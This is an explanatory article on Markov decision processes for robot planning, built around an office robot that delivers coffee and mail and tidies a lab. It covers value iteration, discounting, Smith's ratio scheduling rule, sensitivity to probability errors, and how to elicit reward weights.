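# How Markov decision processes handle risk, side effects and competing tasks in robot planning

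## The office robot as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decision making in which chance partly determines the result of each action. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each result, and a reward for each situation, which is a number expressing how much the designer wants it. Richard Bellman introduced MDPs in 1957, and Ronald Howard's 1960 work supplied much of the early theory. MDPs were used mainly in operations research until artificial intelligence researchers adopted them for planning.

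A robot with more than one job must decide which to do first, how much risk of failure to accept to save time, and how much mess it may leave behind. Solving an MDP makes all three decisions in one calculation, so they are only as good as the probabilities and rewards the designer supplied.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey first published in 1999, explains the model using an office robot that serves one person. The robot fetches coffee on request, brings the mail and keeps a laboratory tidy.

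### States, actions and events

A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the designer thinks the decision needs. Six features make up the state of the office robot's world:

| Feature | Possible values | Robot's actions that change it | Events that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's location | mailroom, coffee room, user's office, hallway, laboratory | move clockwise, move counterclockwise | none |
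| Tidiness of the lab | 0 (messiest) to 4 (tidiest) | tidy: one degree up | mess: one degree down |
| M: mail in the user's mailbox | true or false | pick up mail: becomes false | mail arrives: becomes true |
| RHM: robot has mail | true or false | pick up mail: true; deliver mail: false | none |
| CR: coffee request outstanding | true or false | deliver coffee: becomes false | user asks for coffee: becomes true |
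| RHC: robot has coffee | true or false | get coffee: true; deliver coffee: false | none |

Five locations, five degrees of tidiness and four true-or-false features give 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. The robot has seven actions and may try any of them anywhere, but getting coffee works only in the coffee room and tidying only in the lab. The robot does not control three events: mail arrives, the user asks for coffee, and the lab gets messier. At each stage, the robot takes one action, events may occur, and the world moves to its next state.

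A transition probability, written Pr(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. Suppose the robot is in the hallway, the mailbox is empty, and the robot tries to move to the office. In the survey's example, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, while mail arrives at any stage with probability 0.2. If the move's success and the mail's arrival are independent, the robot reaches the office with the mailbox still empty with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and reaches it with mail waiting with probability 0.18. It stays in the hallway with probability 0.08 (no mail) or 0.02 (mail). These four probabilities add up to 1 and already include the chance of mail arriving.

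Folding events into actions in this way hides a modelling decision about their order. If a letter arrives during the stage in which the robot empties the box, whether the robot leaves with it depends on which happened first. The designer must either give each order a probability or assume that the action always comes before the events.

Writing down the probabilities also takes work, since a full table for one action has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Designers avoid the full table by describing an action's effect on each feature separately. For example, moving counterclockwise affects only the location, and the next location depends only on the present one. Boutilier and colleagues need just 66 numbers for that action, including the effects of events.

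### The Markov assumption

All these probabilities depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. This is the Markov assumption, which gives the model its name:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁, …, S₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state at stage t. Once the robot has the present state, its history adds nothing to the prediction.

The Markov assumption is about the state description, and a designer can usually make it true by adding detail to the state. Rewards that depend only on the present state raise the same difficulty. Suppose mail must never sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. The feature M records that mail is waiting but not how long it has waited, so two situations that the user would judge quite differently count as one state. Adding the age of the mail to the state fixes this, but a counter from 0 to 10 increases the number of states from 400 to 4,400, and every action then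 needs a rule for updating the counter.

Most work on the robot also assumes the model is stationary, meaning that the probabilities are the same at every stage. A user who wants coffee mainly at nine in the morning would break that assumption, and the fix is again to add a feature, in this case the time of day.

### Rewards, returns and horizons

A reward, R(s), is the number the designer assigns to being in state s for one stage. Negative rewards are penalties. For the office robot, Boutilier and colleagues suggest −3 while a coffee request is outstanding, −2 while mail is undelivered (in the box or in the robot's hands), and −1 for each degree the lab falls short of perfect tidiness. If a request is pending, there is no undelivered mail and the lab is at tidiness 3, one degree short of perfect, the reward for the stage is −3 − 1 = −4. The worst state scores −9 and the best scores 0. An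 action cost, C(a), is a number subtracted for taking action a, such as 1 for every move to reflect battery use or wear.

The return is the sum of rewards minus costs over one run. The survey calculates it for a short run with a different reward, which gives 10 for every stage in which neither the mailbox nor the robot holds mail. The robot also gets this reward if it has lost the mail on the way. In the example, the robot waits in the mailroom with the box empty, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, moves twice to reach the office and hands it over. The first and last of the six states give a reward of 10 each, so the return is 20, or 16 if every action except waiting costs 1.

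A Markov decision process also requires choosing a horizon, the number of stages over which rewards are added. A robot that the user switches off after eight more actions has a finite horizon of eight. *Prototypical Applications* in the online textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which has its own delivery robot example, describes two other cases. A robot with a fixed set of goals has an indefinite horizon, because it will stop but nobody can tell in advance when. A robot with ongoing requests, such as delivering mail whenever it arrives, has an infinite horizon.

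Over an infinite horizon plain sums break down, because a good policy and a mediocre one may both add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which reward is multiplied for each stage of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten stages away counts for about 35% of its face value, and the whole infinite future can never be worth more than ten times the best single stage, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For the mail run above, with action costs, the discounted return is

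10 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − 0.6561 + 0.59049 × 10 ≈ 12.8

The survey prints 12.2, because its discounted sum also charges for an action taken in the final state.

A discount factor makes sense for a robot that might break down. If the robot survives each stage with probability γ, the discounted return is the total reward it can expect before it fails. Without a reason like this, discounting is hard to defend, as Boutilier and colleagues concede for many realistic problems. For example, the user wants Thursday's coffee as much as Monday's. The robot could instead maximize its average reward per stage, but then it could waste its first week without lowering that average. *Decision Processes* on artint.info, from the later edition of the same textbook, gives the example of a reward of 1,000,000 followed by an endless run of 1s, which has the same average as a 0 followed by the same run.

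### Policies, value and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Where the number of stages left matters, the action depends on that too. "If there is a request and the robot has no coffee, go to the coffee room" is part of a policy. A complete policy covers all 400 states, including those the robot will never reach.

A policy can use only what the robot can observe. In one variant, the robot has a mail sensor that works only in the mailroom, where it misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail that is not there 5% of the time. Anywhere else, it always reports no mail. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, which is far harder to solve because the robot must act on a probability for each state. The survey's coffee-and-mail calculations, and the ones that follow, assume that the robot observes the true state at every stage.

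The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards: the average over all the ways chance might turn out, each counted in proportion to its probability. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Searching for one by trial is hopeless, since 7 actions in 400 states allow 7⁴⁰⁰ policies even if the stage plays no part, a number with 339 digits. Bellman's equation makes the search unnecessary. Let Vₜ(s) be the best value obtainable from state s with t stages to go. Then

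V₀(s) = R(s)

Vₜ(s) = R(s) + maxₐ { −C(a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₋₁(s′) }

In words: collect the reward of the present state, then choose the action for which the expected value of the next state, less the action's cost, is greatest. (The survey writes +C(a) at this point, although it subtracts costs elsewhere; with the minus sign a cost is a positive number throughout.)

Value iteration solves the equation by working backwards. The computer starts with the value of every state when no stages are left, which is the state's reward. It then uses these values to compute the values with one stage left, uses those to compute the values with two, and so on up to the horizon. At each step it records the best action for each state, and these recorded actions make up the optimal policy.

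In a simplified example, the robot is in the office with coffee, and a request is open. The example ignores mail, tidiness and action costs, so the only reward is −3 for each stage with an open request. Delivery satisfies the request with probability 0.95; otherwise the robot spills the coffee and the request stays open. If no request is open, a new one arrives with probability 0.2.

With one stage to go, delivering gives −3 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−3) = −3.15. Doing anything else gives −3 − 3 = −6. The two-stage calculation also uses two other one-stage values: an open request with no coffee in hand is worth −6, and no request is worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, since one may come in. With two stages to go, delivering is worth −3 + 0.95 × (−0.6) + 0.05 × (−6) = −3.87, while holding the coffee for a stage and then delivering is worth −3 − 3.15 = −6.15, so the robot delivers at once. These values include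 the chance of another request, although the designer wrote no rule about preparing for one.

The equation counts the reward of the current state at every stage, including the first and the last, so a run of t actions collects t + 1 rewards. Other sources, such as artint.info, attach reward to the step from one state to the next and write it as R(s, a, s′). Under the survey's convention, satisfying a request one stage earlier avoids one more penalty, so acting sooner raises the robot's total reward even without discounting. A reward for "no mail waiting" is likewise counted at every stage when no mail is waiting, whereas a reward attached to the delivery step is counted only once.

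The same procedure works for an infinite horizon if the sum is multiplied by γ. The values converge with repeated iteration, and Howard proved that some optimal policy does not depend on the stage, because the robot always has an infinite future ahead, however long it has been running.

### Why a goal describes this job badly

In classical artificial intelligence planning, the designer specifies a set of goal states, and any sequence of actions that ends in one of them is a solution. For the office robot, the obvious goal is "lab tidy, no mail, no request", but this state does not last. If mail and coffee requests each arrive with probability 0.2 per stage, the chance that neither comes during a given stage is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The goal state therefore lasts fewer than three stages on average, even if the lab stays tidy. A plan that ends at the goal specifies no actions for the rest of the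 day.

The goal also doesn't specify where the robot should wait once it has been met, though some locations are better than others. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the robot should wait in the coffee room when requests are frequent and the penalty for an open one is heavy. Each move toward the coffee room takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 stages on average, so under the penalties above, every move the robot could have made before a request arrived adds about 3.3 in penalties. Whether avoiding these penalties outweighs the advantage of waiting by the mailbox depends on how often each event occurs and how heavily each delay is penalized, and value iteration calculates this trade-off.

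Recent work on household and restaurant robots suggests how much this foresight helps. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) uses the term "preparation" for rearranging the surroundings before any task arrives, to lower the expected cost of the next one. Talukder, Phillips and Stein (2026), in *Courteous Anticipation*, tested the idea in a simulated restaurant, where a planner chose how to finish the current task by also counting the expected cost of the next. A cook robot working alone averaged 456 seconds per task with this foresight and 510 without it. In another trial, a cook and a server were joined by a cleaning robot that had no orders of its own and used its idle time to prepare the kitchen, and the average time per task fell from 507 seconds to 263. Part of that gain came from having an extra robot, so the cook's 10.5%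 reduction is the better guide for a single office robot. These planners are cruder than a full MDP because they look only one task ahead and treat actions as certain, but they run in environments with far more than 400 states.

A reward can express a goal, so the two are compatible in principle. Dearden and Boutilier (2013), in *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, a paper from 1994, assign a reward of 0 in goal states and −1 everywhere else, so the robot does best by reaching a goal in as few moves as possible. If the robot instead receives a single reward of 1 on entering a goal state it never leaves, and actions carry no penalty, the value of a state equals the probability of reaching the goal from it.

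Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, use that probability to set a different standard of success: a plan must reach the goal with at least a given probability. If the user must get coffee with probability 0.9, a single delivery at 95% reliability meets the requirement, but so does a plan in which the robot first wanders for sixty stages. At −3 per stage of waiting, the difference between six stages and sixty is 162 points, which the threshold does not take into account. Maximizing the probability does not solve the problem either. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, observe that a traveller might have to triple the journey time to raise the chance of arriving from 95% to 96%.

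Expected reward has the opposite weakness, since it guarantees no minimum probability of success. If the reward for mail is high enough and the reward for coffee low enough, the best policy may leave the user without coffee all morning. A guaranteed minimum matters most where failure is permanent. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy can reach the goal. A delivery robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs is in such a state. Roche and colleagues combine the two standards by seeking the lowest-cost successful runs among policies that meet a minimum probability of success, and they derive how large a bonus for reaching the goal must be for the best policy to meet that minimum. Expected reward is the more natural choice for coffee and mail, because a failed delivery usually means another trip and the requests never stop.

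### Two smaller robots

Dearden and Boutilier's robot only fetches coffee. It has to leave the office to buy the coffee, and if it moves through rain without an umbrella, it gets wet with probability 0.9. Its reward depends on whether the user has coffee and whether the robot is wet.

Boutilier and colleagues also give a smaller version of their robot problem that can be solved by hand. It drops locations, tidiness and events, and keeps the variables M, RHM, CR and RHC, which give 16 states. Of the four remaining actions, getting coffee, picking up mail and delivering mail that the robot holds always succeed. Delivering coffee succeeds with probability 0.3; otherwise nothing changes and the robot can try again. The robot receives a reward of 3 for each stage without an outstanding coffee request and 1 for each stage in which M is false, and actions carry no penalty. Even in this small version,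 the robot's choice between coffee and mail depends on how many stages remain.

The symbol M means different things in the two models. In the full model, M stands for mail in the mailbox, so it becomes false when the robot picks up the mail. In the small model, M stays true until the robot delivers the mail, so it stands for mail that the user has not yet received. The reward of 1 depends on this second meaning. If the reward were attached to the full model's M, the robot would start earning it as soon as it emptied the mailbox, whether or not the user ever received the mail.

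## How an uncertain action changes which task comes first

In Boutilier, Dean and Hanks's small robot problem, coffee is worth 3 per stage but each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, while mail is worth 1 and its delivery always succeeds. The best order of work depends on how many stages remain and what the robot is already holding, even though the rewards don't change. The calculations here take those rewards as given.

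### One, two and three stages left

Suppose that both jobs are open, the robot holds both the coffee and the mail, and it has one action left. The present state brings no reward and actions cost nothing, so only the reward of the final state matters:

Deliver mail: 1.0 × 1 = 1.0

Deliver coffee: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.9

The robot delivers the mail. Boutilier and colleagues attribute this choice to the risk that the coffee delivery fails, but the choice does not depend on aversion to risk. A coffee delivery that always succeeded and brought a reward of 0.9 would still be worth less than the mail delivery, by the same margin.

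Now suppose the robot's hands are empty. With two stages left it can fetch one item and try once to deliver it, so the comparison is again 1.0 for mail against 0.9 for coffee, and it fetches the mail. With three stages left, fetching coffee leaves time for two delivery attempts. If the first succeeds (probability 0.3), the last two states each bring a reward of 3. If the first fails and the second succeeds (probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), only the last state does. Mail is certain to arrive after two actions, and brings a reward of 1 in each of the last two states:

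Fetch coffee: 0.3 × 6 + 0.21 × 3 = 2.43

Fetch mail: 1 + 1 = 2.0

One more stage has reversed the order, because it gives the unreliable action a second chance.

Value iteration finds these numbers without listing the possible runs. Five of the nine rows in the survey's value table are enough to follow it:

| Jobs still open | Robot holds | Value, 0 stages left | Value, 1 stage left | Best action | Value, 2 stages left | Best action |
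|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee and mail | nothing | 0 | 0 | any | 1 | pick up mail |
| coffee and mail | mail | 0 | 1 | deliver mail | 2 | deliver mail |
| coffee and mail | coffee | 0 | 0.9 | deliver coffee | 2.43 | deliver coffee |
| coffee and mail | both | 0 | 1 | deliver mail | 2.9 | deliver mail |
| coffee | coffee | 1 | 2.9 | deliver coffee | 5.43 | deliver coffee |

When the robot has three stages left and empty hands, fetching coffee takes it to the state in the third row, which is worth 2.43 with two stages left. Fetching mail takes it to the state in the second row, which is worth 2.

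Boutilier and colleagues add that with any larger number of stages the robot should fetch and deliver the coffee first, and they give coffee's larger reward as the reason. The claim is correct for these numbers, but the reason is incomplete. If the coffee reward were 2, it would still be larger than the mail reward of 1, yet the robot should fetch the mail first however many stages remain. The thresholds and other figures that follow are calculated from the survey's example and do not appear in it.

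### Both items in hand

When the robot is carrying both items, it can deliver the mail and then make one attempt to deliver the coffee, or do these in the reverse order. After two actions, either plan leaves the user with the mail and a 0.3 probability of having the coffee. The order therefore affects only the reward for the state between the two actions, which is 1 if the mail goes first and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average if the coffee goes first.

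Doing the mail first is therefore better by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a longer horizon does not change this, because everything after the second action is the same. With two stages left, mail first is worth 2.9 and coffee first 2.8; with three stages left, they are worth 5.43 and 5.33. A robot that always delivered the coffee before starting on the mail would lose 0.1 on every attempt. It needs 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 attempts on average, so it would lose about 0.33 in total over a long run.

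Coffee goes first when 0.3 times its reward is greater than 1, so the reward must be above about 3.33. A reward of 3 gives 0.9, which is slightly too low.

### Empty hands

When the robot's hands are empty, it must also count the time needed to fetch each item. Mail takes two stages, one to pick it up and one to deliver it. Coffee takes one stage to fetch and 3.33 to deliver on average, or 4.33 in all.

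Suppose many stages remain. Doing the mail first delays the coffee by two stages, at a cost of 3 each, or 6. Doing the coffee first delays the mail by 4.33 stages on average, at a cost of 1 each, or 4.33. Coffee first therefore wins by 1.67. Another way to make the comparison is to divide each job's reward by the time it takes:

Coffee: 3 / 4.33 ≈ 0.69 per stage

Mail: 1 / 2 = 0.50 per stage

Coffee goes first when w / 4.33 is greater than 1/2. The coffee reward w must therefore exceed about 2.17, so a reward of 2 is too low.

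With few stages left, the threshold is higher:

| Stages left, hands empty | Advantage of fetching coffee first | Coffee reward above which coffee goes first | Delivery probability above which coffee goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.47 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 2.25 | 0.21 |
| very many | 1.67 | 2.17 | 0.20 |

The delivery probability stays at 0.3 in the third column, and the coffee reward stays at 3 in the last. A short horizon favours mail because coffee is more likely than mail to be unfinished when the run ends. Each further stage closes 30% of the remaining gap between the advantage and its limit of 1.67, because one more attempt has a 0.3 chance of succeeding.

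That limit is a single gain, because once both jobs are done the robot receives 4 per stage whichever it did first. A designer who ranked policies by average reward per stage over an infinite horizon would therefore see no difference between the two orders.

### Reward divided by expected time

The comparison of 0.69 with 0.50 is an instance of a rule from scheduling theory. Each job j has a duration pⱼ and a weight wⱼ, the penalty for each unit of time it remains unfinished. If job j finishes at time Cⱼ, the total penalty is Σ wⱼCⱼ. Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single-stage production*, showed that doing the jobs in decreasing order of wⱼ/pⱼ minimizes this total on a single machine. The robot's problem has the same form when the horizon is long, because each job's reward is forfeited at every stage in which the job is unfinished, so maximizing the return means minimizing the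 total forfeited.

Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, an unfinished textbook on machine scheduling, include a proof that again swaps neighbouring jobs. Suppose job i comes immediately before job j. Exchanging them makes i wait pⱼ longer and lets j finish pᵢ sooner, while every other job finishes when it did before. The exchange therefore saves

wⱼpᵢ − wᵢpⱼ

which is positive exactly when wⱼ/pⱼ is greater than wᵢ/pᵢ. Any sequence that breaks the ratio order contains such a pair, so an exchange improves it. With mail as job i and coffee as job j, the saving is 3 × 2 − 1 × 4.33 = 1.67, as before.

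When durations are random, the rule uses expected durations in the ratio but is otherwise unchanged. This order minimizes the expected total for a robot that finishes each job before starting the next. Queueing theorists write c for the weight and μ for the completion rate, which is 1 divided by the expected duration. The ratio is then the product cμ, and *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) treats Smith's rule and the "cμ rule" as one policy. For coffee in hand, c = 3 and μ = 0.3, so cμ = 0.9. This is less than the mail's 1.0, so the mail goes first.

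Picking up an item earns nothing by itself but must come before the delivery. If the robot ranked the four steps separately, both fetching steps would score zero and come after the deliveries that depend on them. When a step must come before another that ranks at least as high, Lenstra and Shmoys treat the two as one compound job and add their weights and durations. For coffee, the combined weight divided by the combined duration is (0 + 3) / (1 + 3.33), again 0.69.

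Once the robot holds an item, the fetching stage is behind it and drops out of the ratio. The threshold for coffee therefore depends on what the robot has in its hands. With many stages left:

| Robot holds | Stages to finish mail | Expected stages to finish coffee | Coffee goes first if its reward exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee only | 2 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| nothing | 2 | 4.33 | 2.17 |
| both | 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
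| mail only | 1 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

At a reward of 3, the robot puts coffee first in the top two rows and mail first in the bottom two. The rewards are the same in every row and only the remaining work differs, though someone watching might think the relative importance of the jobs had changed.

### Where the ratio stops working

The ratio is a convenient shortcut, but the office robot could easily fall outside its conditions.

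In the survey's model, the tenth attempt to deliver coffee is as likely to succeed as the first, so the robot never gains by switching to the mail after a failed attempt. Lenstra and Shmoys show that interrupting a job doesn't help if its chance of finishing soon stays constant or rises as work goes on. If that chance falls, interrupting can help. In their extreme example, each job either finishes at once or takes a long time, so the best policy is to try every job for an instant before continuing with any of them.

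A milder version could occur in an office. Suppose that for half of all requests the user is at the desk, where each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and for the other half the user is in a long meeting, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. The robot cannot tell where the user is. The first attempt still succeeds with probability 0.3, but each failure makes the meeting more likely, so the chance of success on the next attempt falls to 0.24 after one failure, 0.19 after two and 0.16 after three.

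The expected number of attempts is now 6, so coffee's ratio is 3/7 ≈ 0.43 and the rule puts mail first. That order loses 29.0 points on average, while completing the coffee first loses 30.0. Under a third policy, the robot fetches the coffee, tries up to three times, and, if all three attempts fail, does the mail before trying again. This policy loses slightly less than either, 28.8 points on average, because after three failures a further attempt is worth 3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.48 per stage, less than the mail's 0.50. To follow it, the robot must keep the number of failed attempts in its state, since the Markov assumption would not hold otherwise.

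Travel makes the tasks harder to order. In Smith's problem, a job takes equally long wherever it comes in the sequence, but once the robot has a location, the time needed to fetch the mail depends on whether it starts from the office or the coffee room. Lenstra and Shmoys exclude durations that depend on the previous job because they lead to the travelling salesman problem, the hard problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of places. The small model avoids this by leaving out locations.

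Smith's rule also assumes that every job is available at the start, so it doesn't account for new requests. Lenstra and Shmoys note that if some jobs become available later, it can be better to wait or to interrupt the current job. For example, an office robot might delay a long cleaning task because coffee requests usually come at nine.

The penalty for waiting must also grow in proportion to time. A finite horizon breaks this condition because a job still unfinished at the end adds no further penalty, however much longer it would have taken. A penalty that rises faster as requests pile up also breaks it. For that case, *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020) replaces c with the marginal cost, the rate at which the penalty rises with queue length. Suppose x open coffee requests incur a penalty of 1.5x² per stage. The marginal cost is 3x, so one request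 gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and mail in hand goes first, while two requests give 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and coffee goes first. The paper proves this rule optimal only in a limiting case.

Finally, the rule is for one robot. If two identical robots share a list of jobs in ratio order and durations are certain, the total cost is at most about 1.21 times the minimum. With random durations, there is no such limit. *Generalizing the Kawaguchi-Kyan bound to stochastic parallel machine scheduling* (2018) reports that, for any factor, some set of jobs on parallel machines makes the rule worse than the best policy by at least that factor.

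Value iteration does not require these conditions. Its model can include locations, new task arrivals and a count of failed attempts, but each addition multiplies the number of states. The result is a table of actions, with no simple ratio to explain why one task comes before another.

### Discounting

A discount factor makes delayed rewards count for less, which favours the job that finishes sooner. Lenstra and Shmoys give a discounted form of the ratio rule for jobs that pay a sum w on completion. In an equivalent form, it ranks them by w / (e^(rp) − 1), where r is the discount rate. The robot's rewards fit this form, because a reward received at every stage from completion onwards is worth a fixed multiple of the same reward paid once. Averaging over the number of delivery attempts gives the threshold for a robot with empty hands and an infinite horizon. Coffee goes first if its reward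 exceeds

(1 + 0.3γ) / (0.3 × (1 + γ))

The coffee reward above which coffee should come first approaches the earlier 2.17 as γ approaches 1. It is 2.23 at γ = 0.9 and 2.56 at γ = 0.5. A coffee reward of 2.2 would therefore put coffee first without discounting but mail first at γ = 0.9. If γ is the chance that the robot survives another stage, a fragile robot should favour the job it can finish quickly.

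Discounting has little effect here. At the survey's reward of 3, coffee stays first unless γ falls below 1/6, which would mean the robot had less than a 17% chance of surviving each stage. When the robot holds both items, discounting cannot change the order, because multiplying mail's 0.1 advantage by γ shrinks it but never reverses it.

### Errors in the success probability

The delivery probability of 0.3 has more influence on the order, and it is also the number the designer is least likely to know exactly. With both items in hand and a coffee reward of 3, coffee goes first if the probability exceeds 1/3, which is only about 0.03 above the estimate. With empty hands and a long horizon, the order changes at 0.2, so only a larger error in the estimate would affect it.

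Recorded trials can narrow the uncertainty, but the first case needs many of them. If the true probability is 0.3, the designer needs about 750 trials for the gap between 0.3 and 1/3 to equal two standard errors. Separating 0.3 from 0.2 by the same standard takes about 84 trials.

An error in the estimated probability can reverse the order of the tasks but reduce the total reward only slightly. Suppose the true probability is 0.35. The robot holding both items should deliver the coffee first, but a planner using 0.3 sends it to deliver the mail. Over a long run, this loses 3 − 1/0.35 ≈ 0.14 points. The loss is small because a small error can reverse the order only when the two orders are nearly tied. Spending weeks on 750 trials to avoid this loss would make little sense for one pair of deliveries, although the loss recurs with every new pair.

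Large errors in the assumed probability lose more points. If deliveries succeed with probability 0.1 and the planner assumes 0.3, coffee takes 11 stages on average from empty hands, not 4.33. The planner still fetches coffee first and loses 46 points on average, 12% more than the 41 it would lose by doing the mail first. Underestimating the probability can increase the loss by a larger percentage. If deliveries succeed 90% of the time and the robot holds both items, a planner that assumes 0.3 delivers the mail first and loses 7.3 points, 35% more than the 5.4 it would lose by delivering the coffee first.

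Ayalon and Cohen (2026), in *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, work out how much such errors can worsen a schedule. Suppose each job's true duration lies between its estimate and α times its estimate. On one machine that finishes each job before starting the next, the order based on the estimates gives a total weighted completion time at most √α times the minimum. If some estimates are too high and others too low, α is the largest overestimate factor multiplied by the largest underestimate factor. The worst case arises when the jobs look equally urgent from their estimates and the ones placed first run over. No deterministic method that uses the same estimates and never interrupts a job can guarantee a better factor.

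The bound also applies to the robot's average durations, because the expected cost of a fixed order on one machine depends only on those averages. When deliveries succeed with probability 0.1, coffee takes 11/4.33 ≈ 2.5 times as long as estimated, so the cost could be at most 59% above the minimum. It is actually 12% above. The bound only limits the cost of waiting relative to the best order, so the user may still wait a long time for coffee. At this probability, even the best order leaves the request open for 13 stages on average.

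The robot can also correct the estimate as it works, since every delivery attempt is another trial. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* describes earlier work on a single server that applies the cμ rule to its running estimates. That server's total loss relative to one that knows the true values from the start stays finite.

A correction of this kind can change the robot's priorities even if the rewards stay the same. Suppose the rewards are 3 for coffee and 1 for mail, and a new type of cup spills more often, lowering the delivery probability from 0.3 to 0.15. A robot with empty hands and many stages ahead then switches from coffee first to mail first. The ratio of rewards therefore doesn't guarantee "coffee before mail", even if the designer chose it for that purpose. If the robot already holds the mail and has yet to fetch the coffee, it puts coffee first only if the coffee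 reward exceeds 4.33 with the old cups or 7.67 with the new ones. With a single stage left, no coffee reward is large enough, because the robot can only deliver the mail.

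## Weights, limits and strict priorities between competing tasks

The calculations so far weighted each task and added up the results, which does not guarantee that the robot will do the tasks in any particular order. A designer can instead set a limit on one total while optimizing another, or rank the tasks so that a lower one never outweighs a higher one. The same robot can act differently in the same situation depending on which method the designer chooses.

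### When penalties can be added

Boutilier and colleagues add up penalties for an open coffee request (−3), undelivered mail (−2) and each degree of untidiness in the lab (−1). This sum needs only three weights, while a general reward function needs a number for each of the 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations of these features.

In return, the designer assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. The condition for this comes from multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. Let x and x′ be two values of one feature, and y and y′ two values of another. The features are additively independent if, for all such values, the user is indifferent between these gambles:

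A: half a chance of (x, y), half a chance of (x′, y′)

B: half a chance of (x, y′), half a chance of (x′, y)

Each value of each feature has the same probability in both gambles, and only the combinations of values differ. If the user is indifferent between the gambles, then u(x, y) + u(x′, y′) = u(x, y′) + u(x′, y), where u is the user's utility. Setting u(x′, y′) = 0 as a reference point gives u(x, y) = u(x, y′) + u(x′, y), which is one term for x plus one term for y.

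Gamble A is an even chance of having both coffee and mail outstanding or neither, and gamble B is an even chance of having only the coffee or only the mail outstanding. Under the survey's penalties, both average −2.5. But if the user reads the mail while waiting for coffee, a stage with both outstanding might be far worse than the sum of the two penalties, say −8. Gamble A then averages −4 while gamble B still averages −2.5, so the user prefers B, a preference that no choice of weights for coffee and mail can express.

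The designer can repair the reward by adding a further −3 for each stage in which both jobs are outstanding, which can change the robot's plan. Suppose the coffee penalty is 5 and the mail penalty 2, the robot's hands are empty, and the jobs take 4.33 and 2 stages as before. Without the extra term, doing the coffee first loses 34.3 points and doing the mail first loses 35.7. With it, the losses are 47.3 and 41.7, so the mail should go first, because finishing the shorter job first leaves fewer stages with both outstanding. Smith's ratio no longer determines the better order, because it requires a separate penalty for each job.

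The return also adds rewards over stages, a separate assumption that makes one wait of twenty stages as bad as two waits of ten. For users who do not judge delays this way, Boutilier and colleagues point to a planning model by Haddawy and Hanks that scores deadlines and partly achieved goals directly.

### What a weight means and how to ask for one

Weights set how much the tasks count against each other at each stage. With weights of −3 for an open coffee request, −2 for undelivered mail and −1 for each degree the lab is short of tidy, one stage with an open request is as bad as 1.5 stages with undelivered mail, or three stages with the lab one degree short. The largest weight doesn't always make coffee the most important task, because a lab at level 0 loses 4 points per stage, more than an open request does. If the designer recorded tidiness on a scale from 0 to 40 and kept the same weight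 per degree, the lab would dominate the other tasks even though the user's wishes hadn't changed.

For the same reason, asking a user to rate coffee and mail "from 1 to 10" produces numbers with no clear use, because the question includes no amounts. It is better to ask for an indifference point: "Your coffee request stays open for ten minutes. How long would your mail have to wait to be equally annoying?" If the answer is fifteen minutes, the coffee and mail penalties are in the ratio 3 to 2. If the user finds the same coffee delay as annoying as thirty minutes with the lab one degree short of tidy, the coffee and tidiness penalties are in the ratio 3 to 1. The designer can choose one weight freely, so three tasks need only two answers.

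The designer can ask further questions to test whether the weighted sum fits. The two answers imply that ten minutes of waiting mail is as bad as twenty minutes of slight untidiness, and the designer can ask directly whether that is right. Repeating the coffee question with an hour's wait tests whether the penalty grows in proportion to time. Repeating it with the lab in chaos, or offering the gambles above, tests independence.

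Penalties per stage also need care when the model contains one-time penalties. If the designer shortens a stage from a minute to ten seconds, a request that waits ten minutes incurs six times as many penalties, while spilling coffee on the carpet still incurs a fixed penalty once. Relative to waiting, the spill then has one-sixth of its earlier weight.

The answers need not be very exact. Take a morning with one coffee request open, one letter in the mailbox and the lab at tidiness 2. The robot starts with empty hands and nothing else arrives. Coffee and mail work as in the small model without locations, and each attempt at tidying succeeds half the time, so one degree takes two stages on average. The reward divided by expected time is then

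Mail: 2 / 2 = 1.00

Coffee: 3 / 4.33 ≈ 0.69

One degree of tidying: 1 / 2 = 0.50

The robot does the mail, then the coffee, then the tidying. With the other weights fixed, any coffee penalty between 2.17 and 4.33 gives this order, so the designer doesn't need to know whether the right penalty is 2.8 or 3.2.

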